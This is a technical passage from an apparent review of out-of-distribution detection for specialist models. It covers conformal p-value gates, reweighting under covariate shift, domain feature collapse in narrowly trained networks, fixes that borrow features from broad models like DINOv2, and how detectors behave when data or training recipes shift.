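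Their score measures how easily the model's answer changes when some of its neurons are switched off. The idea is that a network stores familiar material redundantly, across many neurons, so an in-domain answer should survive more damage. For each question, the system does the following:

1. It records the model's normal answer and lists the 30 most active neurons in one layer at the last token.
2. It switches off five of them, gets a new answer, and asks a version of GPT-4o whether the meaning has changed. If not, it switches off five more, up to the limit of 30.
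3. The score is one minus the fraction of the layer's neurons that it had to switch off. It compares this with calibration scores to get a p-value.
4. It repeats this for layers 7, 15 and 22 and combines the three p-values by doubling their average.

The average must be doubled because the three p-values come from the same question and may be strongly dependent. P-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 combine to 0.04, which is below 0.05, but 0.01, 0.04 and 0.10 combine to 0.10. A simple majority vote among the layers would have no guarantee.

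The foreign questions came from COVID-QA, which is based on research articles about COVID-19, and MedMCQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Gupta and colleagues removed the eye questions from MedMCQA when they tested EYE-LLaMA. Both sets are medical, so the test is harder than one with, say, questions about football. The AUROCs were:

| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
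|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The final figures are good, but the gap between the first two rows is puzzling. A p-value from one layer depends only on where the score ranks in the calibration set, so converting scores to p-values can create ties but cannot reverse the order of two questions. The conversion should therefore hardly affect the AUROC. The improvement probably comes from another difference between the two methods, perhaps in how they treat questions whose answers never change.

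The score may also partly reflect question format. Gupta and colleagues found that answers to multiple-choice questions changed more easily, and MedMCQA contains only multiple-choice questions. But format probably doesn't explain the whole score, because the detector also reached 0.82 when EYE-LLaMA received MentaLLaMA's questions, which are long and descriptive.

The false alarm rate of EYE-LLaMA's detector stayed within the bound at every threshold tested, from 0 to 0.5. MentaLLaMA's exceeded the bound at some of the higher thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to calibration data that did not represent the training distribution well. If no answer changes in any layer, the system assumes that the question is in-distribution. This happened for 3% of EYE-LLaMA's questions, and the detector would miss any out-of-distribution question among them.

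An AUROC also does not show whether the detector can work at a strict threshold. The method switches off neurons five at a time, up to 30, so a layer's score can take only about six values, and many questions tie. In one sample of eye questions, switching off at most 10 neurons in layer 15 changed 59% of answers. If switching off the first five neurons in a layer changes the answers to 20% of calibration questions, no question can get a p-value below 0.2 from that layer, even if it is far out of distribution. A detector using only that layer would meet a 5% bound, but only because it would never refuse a question. The method is also slow, since one question can require more than a dozen extra answers from the model.

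### Reweighting when the data shift

A new scanner or a new group of patients breaks exchangeability even if every input is still in scope. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair the guarantee by weighting the calibration examples. Each gets as its weight w(x) the likelihood ratio of the new distribution to the old one. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the corresponding p-value for outlier detection:

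p = (w(new input) + total weight of calibration examples at least as extreme) / (total weight of all examples, including the new input).

Suppose a calibration set has 90 slides from an old scanner and 9 from a new one, matching the proportions in the old population, but half of the slides in deployment come from the new scanner. The weights are 0.55 for old-scanner slides and 5.5 for new-scanner slides. A new-scanner slide arrives, and two calibration slides, both from the new scanner, look at least as foreign as it does. The ordinary p-value is 0.03, so the gate would refuse the slide. The weighted p-value is (5.5 + 11)/104.5 = 0.16, so the gate accepts it. This is correct, since the slide looked odd only because new-scanner slides were scarce in the calibration set.

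Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections. After they shifted the data, prediction intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time without weights and 90.8% of the time with the true weights. Weighting made the results vary more between trials, because a few examples carried most of the weight. In the scanner example, a common formula for effective sample size (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of their squares) gives about 33 slides instead of 99.

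With so little data, the gate may be unable to refuse some inputs. The smallest weighted p-value a new-scanner slide can get is 5.5/104.5, or 0.053, so at the 5% level the gate would accept every slide from the new scanner. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) studies weighted detection in such low-data settings and notes that weighted p-values can lose the kind of dependence that makes Benjamini–Hochberg safe. Jin and Candès designed a replacement procedure for this case, and *Almost Controlled* (2026) examines whether Benjamini–Hochberg still works.

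Weighted guarantees are averages over calibration sets too. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives a guarantee for a single deployed calibration set. In its example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the training data but 1% of the test population, so its members get a weight of about 21. Earlier worst-case bounds effectively shrink the calibration set by a factor of 21. The paper shows that the main penalty depends on the average weight in the most heavily weighted part of the test population. For a 5% error target, that average is 5.2, so the penalty is about a quarter as large. The method requires a known upper limit on the weights.

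The owner usually has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee is exact only with the true ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, for example by giving recent examples more weight than old ones. They then bound the damage. For independent data, the error rate exceeds its target by at most

2 Σ w̃ᵢ · d(i, new),

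where w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration example i as a share of the total, and d is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced example i and the one that produced the new input. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same inputs. If every calibration example came from a distribution at distance 0.02 from the current one, a 5% false rejection rate could rise to at most 9%.

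Conformal prediction with fixed weights suits slow drift. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell far below their 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while weighted intervals stayed close to it. If nothing has drifted, fixed weights preserve the original guarantee, whereas mistaken likelihood-ratio weights can break it. But Barber and colleagues warn that the result is meaningless when the bound is very large.

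### Inputs unlike any calibration data

Neither kind of weighting works for a handwritten digit among tissue slides, for which the likelihood ratio is infinite. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, states that the calibration distribution must be able to produce every input seen in deployment. In Barber and colleagues' bound, the distance between digits and slides is 1, so the permitted loss of coverage is 100%.

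Weighting corrects the false rejection rate for in-scope inputs under new conditions. It isn't designed to catch more outsiders, and it can let more of them through. Owners often estimate the weights by comparing calibration data with recent unlabelled traffic. If that traffic contains outsiders, the calibration examples that most resemble them get the largest weights. Those examples are often the oddest in the calibration set, so the outsiders' p-values rise and the gate accepts more of them. To prevent this, the owner would have to remove the outsiders from the traffic before estimating the weights, which is the problem the gate was supposed to solve.

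## Why training on one domain makes outside inputs hard to detect

A conformal gate is only as good as its detection score, and most detection scores use the specialist's own features. The specialist learned those features to tell its classes apart, not to detect outside inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch is the basic reason such scores fail. A network trained to separate cars from trucks need not learn what separates either from a dog. If a dog shares the features that the network uses to recognise trucks, the network will classify it as a truck with high confidence.

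They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on only three of CIFAR-10's classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images correctly. But the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network can recognise cats in this task using any feature that distinguishes animals from vehicles, and dogs share those features.

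### Features that cannot separate the groups

A low AUROC can come from the features or from the score computed on them. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and built "oracles" for them, linear classifiers that learn from the features of both familiar and foreign images. Real detectors don't have this advantage. When tested on new images from the harder foreign collections, even the oracles could not cleanly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues treat the gap between an oracle's AUROC and 1 as an error that no score based on those features can remove.

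Because the oracle is linear, another score could in principle beat it. If outside inputs surrounded the familiar ones in feature space, a distance score could separate the two groups, but no flat boundary could. In the experiments, though, the oracle always beat the best of six standard scores on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs similar to ImageNet's but of other classes.

Even when the features contain a useful difference, a distance score may miss it because the score also counts differences that don't matter. Li and colleagues used the foreign images to find the 32 to 256 feature directions that worked best for the Mahalanobis distance. Using only those directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and of wildlife, so an owner who doesn't know what foreign inputs will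 arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

Larger models help, but slowly. The largest one tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled internet images. Its oracle still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

Scores based on the logits have the same problems. They also mix uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about whether the input is in-distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier's choice of label is uncertain even though the photographs are in-distribution. The logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

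Li and colleagues found the same weakness in text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, MultiNLI. A threshold that accepted 95% of MultiNLI examples also accepted over 95% of examples from SNLI and over 92% from QNLI. The SNLI result is weak evidence of a problem, because SNLI has the same task and labels as MultiNLI and the model may well answer correctly. QNLI is a better test because it has a different task, judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

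### The theory of domain feature collapse

Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why this problem should be worse for specialists than for models trained on varied data. They divide the information in an input x into class features, x_y, and domain features, x_d. The class features are the smallest set of features that determines the label. The domain features are the smallest set that determines what kind of data the input is, and they are defined to be statistically independent of the class features. In a colon slide, the class features might include the arrangement of the cells, and the domain features might include whatever marks the image as a microscope slide.

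In a varied dataset, knowing the kind of scene helps predict the label. An underwater scene makes "shark" more likely and "truck" less likely. In a single-domain dataset, every example comes from the same domain, so knowing the domain does not help.

The theorem is about a representation z, such as the features a network computes. It uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how many bits a reveals about b. Training is assumed to minimise

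L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y).

The first term penalises the network for keeping information about the input, the second rewards it for keeping information about the label y, and β sets the balance between them. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything in the input that helps to predict the label. The theorem states that any sufficient representation that minimises L has I(x_d; z) = 0, which means it contains no information about the domain features.

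The proof goes as follows:

1. All sufficient representations have the same information about the label, so the second term of L is the same for all of them.
2. The network computes z from x without randomness, so I(x; z) equals the entropy of z, which is its size in bits. The best sufficient representation is therefore the smallest.
3. A representation of the domain features alone is not sufficient, because they are independent of the label.
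4. A representation of both kinds of features needs extra bits for the domain features, and these bits do not improve the prediction. The smallest sufficient representation therefore contains only class features.

For example, the label takes about 2.6 bits if there are six equally common tissue types. If z also encoded which of two equally common background shades a slide had, it would need one more bit, and this would not improve its predictions.

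### Problems with the proof

The theorem constrains z only on the training data, so it does not support Yang and colleagues' claim that the collapse is "mathematically inevitable". A network could give the tissue type for slides and a special value for anything else. On the training slides, it would behave exactly like a network that ignores the domain, so both would have the same entropy and the same loss, and the theorem cannot rule it out. The argument does establish the weaker but still important point that nothing in the training favours the network that would notice a handwritten digit.

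The independence assumption is also doubtful for real images. Purple stain helps identify an image as a tissue slide, but different tissues take up different amounts of it. A network that uses the stain to tell tissues apart will therefore keep some information that separates slides from digits.

Finally, ordinary classifier training has no explicit penalty on I(x; z), so the compression may be incomplete. Yang and colleagues accept this and use Fano's inequality to cover partial collapse. Suppose half of all inputs come from outside the domain, and let d record which ones. Any detector that uses only z then has an error rate e that satisfies

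H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z),

where H_b(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If the features contain 0.5 bits about the domain, the error rate is at least 11%. If they contain 0.1 bits, it is at least 32%.

If a detector makes few errors, the inequality proves that the features contain information about the domain. Many errors could mean either that the information is missing or that the detector uses it badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and say that they never measured I(x_d; z) directly.

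### Eleven narrow datasets

They tested the theory on 11 single-domain image datasets: butterflies, playing cards, colon slides, satellite images, clothing, food, rubbish, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. For each dataset, they held out a random third of the classes, trained a model on the rest, and repeated this five times with different classes held out. The held-out classes served as in-domain OOD inputs, and the eight outside collections from the colon experiment served as out-of-domain inputs.

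The table gives FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. FPR@95 here is the percentage of legitimate images the detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images. The averages exclude the rocks, for reasons explained below.

| Score | Unseen classes (in-domain) | Other kinds of image (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
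| Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, specialist's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance, specialist's features | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours, general model's features | 79.7 | 0.9 |

The general model in the last row is a small DINOv2 with no further training. It almost never confuses a slide with a photograph, but it is worse than the specialist at detecting an unseen class.

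The strongest evidence that narrow training removes information comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned that same DINOv2 on each narrow dataset. With the nearest-neighbour score, its out-of-domain FPR@95 rose from 0.9% to 25.4%, while its in-domain FPR@95 improved from 79.7% to 61.9%. The architecture, starting weights and type of score were the same, so the narrow training must have changed the features, and starting from good weights did not prevent this.

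The results also show that the collapse is incomplete. On kidney tissue, catching 95% of out-of-domain images with the fine-tuned ResNet's energy score meant refusing 79.2% of legitimate ones, but with the Mahalanobis distance it meant refusing only 3.8%. Both scores depend on the same features, so neither could have worked if those features contained nothing about the domain.

### How far the features collapse

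In 2026, Yang and colleagues measured the collapse more directly, by its effect on the geometry of the features. They used the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If λ̂_i is the share of the total variance in direction i, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ_i λ̂_i log λ̂_i).

Six equally important directions give an effective rank of 6, and one dominant direction gives a value close to 1.

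A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but their effective rank was only 5.2 after training on six types of colon tissue and 65.3 after training on 67 kinds of food. In six of eight datasets, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, so the features varied in little besides what separates the classes. The 2026 paper's more modest explanation, that training gives the network "little gradient incentive" to preserve domain features, fits the evidence better than the claim that losing them is inevitable.

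Even in the six collapsed datasets, foreign images had more energy on average than familiar images in the feature directions that the classes did not use. This was true in 28 of 30 training runs. A suitable score can use this difference to detect foreign images, which would explain why the Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to low-variance directions, often does much better than the softmax probability.

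The amount of collapse does not reliably predict how bad detection will be. The rock classifier had the least collapsed features, with an effective rank of 308 for five classes. Yet in the 2025 experiments, the Mahalanobis distance had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 44.2% on rocks, compared with 12.5% on colon slides. The rock dataset is small and its classifier was only about 67% accurate, so detection may have failed because the features were poor in some other way.

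Other work suggests that networks lose useful information at particular stages. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose that small learned weights suppress features that do not help to separate the known classes but could help to recognise an unknown one. Their detector uses the features from before and after the weights are applied, and they found that it needed both. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) examines features that the network never captures, which no change to the final layer can recover. Many detectors look for the absence of familiar features, so they consistently miss anomalies whose novel features were not captured. Adding a measure of what the captured features fail to explain reduced these misses.

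### The Invisible Gorilla effect

A specialist can also miss something foreign in an otherwise normal image. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied a skin lesion classifier given pictures with ink marks on the skin. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black, even though red ink looks more like a lesion.

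The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the game.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on skin photographs, and most were better at detecting ink when its colour resembled a lesion. The nearest-neighbour score, for example, had an AUROC of about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for green, purple and black ink. Because photographs with different ink colours could differ in other ways, the researchers also recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs, keeping the texture the same. Most methods still did better when the chart's colour resembled a lesion.

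Their best evidence about the cause comes from chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright region, and then added small squares to the test images. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3% in AUROC. They then darkened the heart in every training image and trained new classifiers. With these, dark squares were easier to detect, by 4.3%. Since the squares were the same in both experiments, the reversal must have come from what the classifiers had learned to look for.

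Methods that use hidden features lost more performance than methods based on the classifier's outputs. Across the real skin images, feature-based methods dropped by an average of 7.1 percentage points from similar to dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 for output-based methods. Changes in an artefact's colour tended to shift the features along directions in which ordinary images already vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance gives these directions little weight, and Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger drop to this.

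Suppose the features of the training examples have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Black ink moves an image's features by 10 in the first direction, which adds 10²/100 = 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Red ink moves them by only 3 in the second direction but adds 3²/1 = 9, so the smaller change gets a much higher score. The nearest-neighbour score does not divide by the variance, but it can fail in a similar way because the training examples are spread widely along the first direction, and the black-ink image may land close to one of them.

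Extra weight on low-variance directions seemed to help with the narrow datasets, but Li and colleagues found the reverse with ImageNet features. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance in a Mahalanobis model with one that treats all directions equally, the model described familiar images less accurately but detected foreign ones better. No single weighting of the directions suits every kind of foreign input.

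Anthony and colleagues used the colour charts to find the five feature directions most sensitive to an artefact's colour. Removing these directions narrowed the detection gap between ink colours for several methods. But this approach requires examples of artefacts in both similar and dissimilar colours, which a model's owner may not have. Randomly changing the colours of training images had inconsistent effects, and strong changes reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. The missed marks matter because purple ink reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

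### When detection is learnable

These failures raise the question of whether any method could learn to detect foreign inputs from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends an analysis first published in 2022. They use the PAC learning framework, in which a task is learnable if, with high probability, enough examples bring the error within any chosen distance of the best possible. They derive a condition that OOD detection must meet to be learnable, and prove that it is unlearnable in several settings. They also note that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

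If familiar and foreign distributions overlap, meaning they can produce the same input, no detector can always classify that input correctly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that ruling out overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 work. Suppose the training examples are numbers between 0 and 1. The source may produce any number in that range, or only a scattered set of numbers, with foreign inputs falling in the gaps. Any finite sample fits both possibilities, so the sample cannot show whether a detector should accept a new number from one of the gaps.

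Detection becomes learnable if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and refuse everything else, so it never accepts a foreign input. It may refuse familiar inputs at first, but these errors become rarer as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit within a region of known size, the owner can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

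This resembles the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, which needs features that separate familiar inputs from outside ones. The classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave pictures of cats and dogs overlapping features, so a distance score could not reliably tell them apart. More pictures of cats would not fix this. The model's owner has to find features that separate the two.

### Borrowing features from a broad model

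The most effective repairs take those features from a model trained on broad data. Yang and colleagues' 2025 method, domain filtering, combines such a model with the specialist:

1. The owner runs the training images through an unmodified DINOv2 and measures each one's distance to its neighbours. The threshold is the distance that 99% of the training images fall within.
2. If a new input is further away than the threshold, the system refuses it as out-of-domain.
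3. The system checks any remaining input with a score based on the specialist's own features, which may recognise it as an unseen class.

With nearest neighbours as the score in the last step, the filter cut the fine-tuned ResNet's average out-of-domain FPR@95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. The in-domain figure hardly changed, from 64.4% to 64.3%. However, with its threshold fixed at the 99th percentile, the filter also refuses about 1% of ordinary in-scope images before the specialist scores them.

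Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays to test whether DINOv2 did well only because it had seen images like the foreign ones during training. They consider both X-rays and colon slides to be outside its training data. A nearest-neighbour method using DINOv2's features still separated the two almost perfectly, with an FPR@95 of 0.1%.

The averages exclude the rock dataset, where the filter worked badly. Some of its images are not typical pictures of rocks, and one in the marble class shows a kitchen countertop. Such outliers pushed the threshold up to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon slides, so many foreign images passed and the out-of-domain FPR@95 was 52.5%. Lowering the threshold to the 98th percentile reduced this rate to 27.9%. The general features were still useful, since a nearest-neighbour method that used them without the two-stage filter had a rate of 6.6%. Including rocks would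 raise the filter's average from 2.5% to about 7%, still far below the 42% for softmax probability. Owners using this method should check for odd examples in the training data before setting the threshold.

Domain filtering runs a second network on every input. Yang and colleagues' 2026 method, Teacher-Guided Training, uses the broad model only during training. A frozen DINOv2 acts as the teacher. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features and removes the directions that separate the average features of the specialist's classes. What remains describes other properties of the image, such as its style and how it was made. The specialist learns to predict this remainder as well as the class, using the loss

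classification loss + λ · (1 − cosine similarity between the prediction and the remainder).

The owner then discards the teacher and the part of the network that made the extra prediction, so the finished specialist needs no more compute to run.

On eight datasets, including one of rocks, this lowered the Mahalanobis distance's out-of-domain FPR@95 for a ResNet-50 from 25.6% to 13.9%. Unlike domain filtering, it also lowered the FPR@95 for unseen classes, from 70.1% to 59.1%. The effective rank on colon slides rose from 5.2 to 12.1. Classification accuracy improved on average but fell by about 4 percentage points on yoga poses.

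The specialist recovered only part of the teacher's ability to detect out-of-domain inputs. The Mahalanobis distance in the teacher's features had an out-of-domain FPR@95 of 1.1%. When the specialist was also a DINOv2, the training reduced its FPR@95 only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a specialist learns little new from a teacher with the same architecture and starting weights. Keeping the broad model as a separate filter looks like the better protection against out-of-domain inputs if the owner has the computing power to run both models.

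Both methods rely on more than the specialist's narrow data to teach it what lies outside its domain. An owner who chose a specialist to avoid depending on a large general model therefore still has to depend on one to some extent, either in deployment or in training.

A broad model cannot replace the specialist's own features either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) introduced the test with held-out classes to expose the opposite failure, which it calls label blindness. If a model learns its features from an objective independent of the labels, those features may not separate a known class from an unknown one. On colon slides, the Mahalanobis distance in DINOv2's features had an FPR@95 of 0.35% for out-of-domain inputs but 100% for unseen tissue types, meaning the detector would have had to refuse every legitimate slide to catch 95% of the unseen tissue.

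Unseen classes remain harder to detect even when a system uses both kinds of features. In the 2026 experiments, a detector set to catch 95% of images from unseen classes would also refuse at least 59%, on average, of the images the specialist was built to handle.

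## How detectors perform when the data shift

Most of the tests so far compared foreign inputs with in-scope inputs that looked much like the training data. A deployed specialist also receives in-scope inputs whose appearance has changed, for example after a camera is replaced or a new clinic opens. The gate may then reject valid inputs because they look different, or its threshold may no longer fit its scores. It may also accept foreign inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, whether or not the in-scope inputs have changed. These failures need different repairs, and AUROC alone does not distinguish them.

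### A worked example

Suppose a gate's scores for in-scope inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for out-of-scope inputs have mean 1.9 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 refuses 5% of in-scope inputs and 60% of out-of-scope inputs. The owner then installs a new camera, which raises scores by 1 without changing the scope.

| Situation | Threshold | In-scope refused | Out-of-scope refused | AUROC |
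|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 1.645 | 5% | 60% | 0.91 |
| New camera raises every score | 1.645 | 26% | 90% | 0.91 |
| Same, threshold reset | 2.645 | 5% | 60% | 0.91 |
| New camera raises only in-scope scores | 1.645 | 26% | 60% | 0.74 |
| Same, threshold reset | 2.645 | 5% | 23% | 0.74 |
| Old camera, out-of-scope inputs have mean 0.3 | 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 0.58 |

If the new camera raises every score, false rejection rises from 5% to 26%. Of 9,800 in-scope inputs, the gate rejects about 2,540 instead of 490. The AUROC on the new camera is still 0.91 because the order of the scores has not changed, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC would miss the problem. The owner can fix the gate by raising the threshold, which requires only some in-scope pictures from the new camera.

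If the new camera raises only the in-scope scores, a higher threshold brings false rejection back to 5% but lets most foreign inputs through. The owner needs a better score, because the current one no longer reliably separates in-scope inputs taken with the new camera from foreign inputs. The case in the last row also needs a better score, although the in-scope inputs haven't changed.

### Stale thresholds

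In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) used training data to calibrate detectors to refuse 10% of in-distribution inputs. Across 96 settings covering images, text and documents, these detectors refused an average of 19.4% of in-distribution test inputs. Detectors calibrated on held-out test data refused the intended 10.0%.

The scores had spread out rather than moved in one direction. Correcting the average of the features recovered none of the gap, while correcting both the average and the variance with the true values recovered about 75%. Some of the gap may come from calibrating on training examples rather than from a real shift in the data. Either way, the model's owner gets twice as many false rejections as planned.

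*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it live at 12 sites without letting it affect care. The live data had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* studied another system and found that setting a separate threshold for each of three devices cut the number of mammograms flagged by nearly a third. These thresholds are used to flag suspected cancer rather than out-of-scope images, but a fixed cutoff for either purpose fails in the same way when the scores drift.

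### Valid inputs that look different

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods under the same rules. It keeps the foreign classes used for training and tuning separate from those used for testing. In the standard test, a detector must separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from photographs of other classes. The "full-spectrum" test uses the same foreign pictures but adds more pictures of the known classes to the in-distribution side: corrupted photographs, drawings and other renditions, and photographs from a second round of collection.

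On the harder out-of-distribution images, most methods lost more than 0.10 in AUROC. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, fell least, from 0.73 to 0.66. The highest AUROC, 0.70, came from a network trained on mixtures of distorted images, with a score that compares features to a stored pattern for each class.

When Zhang, Yang and colleagues compute a full-spectrum score, they count every refusal of an altered picture as a mistake, because a person would still recognise a blurry dog. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on ordinary photographs to 54% on a set that also included altered ones, so refusing would have prevented a wrong answer in many of those cases. Anthony and colleagues argue that some covariate shifts make the task ill-posed, and that a detector should then flag the input even though the list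 of labels has not changed. A full-spectrum score is therefore hard to interpret for an owner who cares mainly about correct answers.

The ImageNet-OOD dataset makes it clearer what detectors respond to. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) selected its 31,807 photographs of 637 classes from the larger collection that ImageNet came from. They removed classes that overlapped with ImageNet's or that people could not tell apart from them, as with violas and violins. The photographs therefore differ from ImageNet's in what they show, but very little in how people collected them.

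The researchers then set these photographs against altered pictures of known classes, and averaged the results over 13 networks. An ideal detector of new classes would rank every ImageNet-OOD photograph as more foreign than a sketch of a known object. The detectors mostly did the opposite:

| Score | AUROC against ordinary ImageNet photographs | AUROC against sketches of ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
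| Maximum softmax probability | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Energy | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.59 | 0.26 |

About three times in four, the nearest-neighbour score ranked a sketch of a known object as further out of distribution than a photograph of an unknown one.

Sketches might be further from the training data than the new classes are. To check this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a separate network to find pictures at similar distances from their closest ImageNet photograph. At similar distances, energy and two newer scores still detected altered pictures of known classes more readily than new classes. Even zooming in on a photograph can change its score. After a zoom, a classifier was still 98% sure that a photograph of an ostrich showed an ostrich. But ReAct, a score that clips unusually large features, rated the original photograph as more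 familiar than over 99% of the foreign ones and the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61%.

They also ran seven scores on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no training distribution, so a sound detector should perform at chance. But the scores rated heavily blurred images as out-of-distribution and noisy ones as in-distribution. These scores therefore partly reflect the image and the architecture rather than anything the network has learned.

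When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky changed the target to catching wrong answers of any kind, the softmax probability beat the eight other scores on all five tests. The largest logit, one of the eight, ranked new classes no better than the softmax probability did. It had looked slightly better at finding them because it rated misclassified ImageNet photographs as familiar, which a gate meant to prevent errors should not do.

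### Foreign inputs that resemble familiar ones

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests in which the out-of-distribution classes are closely related to the known ones. The detectors tested are based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names.

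The first benchmark, ImageNet-X, splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes in half so that related classes land on opposite sides. For example, Dalmatians are known, while Great Pyrenees dogs are foreign. The second adds altered pictures to both halves, so a detector can't do well just by noticing that a picture has been altered. OpenOOD adds them only to the known side. The third uses wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and satellite images of buildings and land use, with new camera locations and later years as the covariate shift.

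| Detector | Common benchmark | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-X with altered pictures | Wildlife | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (compares the picture with class names) | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| NegLabel (adds names of unrelated things) | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| NegPrompt (learns descriptions of foreign inputs) | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

The nine methods tested scored 4 to 7 points lower on the altered pictures, a smaller drop than most of them had between the common benchmark and ImageNet-X. NegPrompt was the best of the nine on ImageNet-X and the worst on wildlife. On satellite images, all nine scored between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than chance.

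Adapting CLIP to the wildlife task made detection worse. Training on 16 pictures per class raised its accuracy from 8% to 41% but lowered the AUROC of the same detection score from 0.76 to 0.71. This fits the previous section's account of narrow training, though a classifier with 41% accuracy does not represent a finished specialist well.

### Retraining can break a detector

The detector can also become a poor match for its model even when the data haven't changed. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detection methods on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes.

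More accurate classifiers were also better at detecting foreign inputs, as researchers often assume, but only up to about 76% accuracy, the level the original training recipe reached. Above that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose, although the correlation was very weak (−0.08). Some recipes that improve accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so familiar and foreign inputs overlap more.

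The kind of foreign input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The match between detector and training recipe explained another 21%, far more than either the detector or the recipe did alone. Several of the highest-ranked methods did best with the original recipe, on which researchers had probably developed them, and much worse with others. Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods based on distances or feature statistics for models trained with newer recipes. An owner who retrains a specialist model to improve its accuracy should therefore test the detector again, even if the inputs haven't changed.

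Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared detection scores by architecture and strength of shift. They trained VGG-13, an older image network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. To measure the strength of shift, they used CLIP's features to sort out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far. They reported groups of top scores whose differences were not statistically significant, rather than a single best score.

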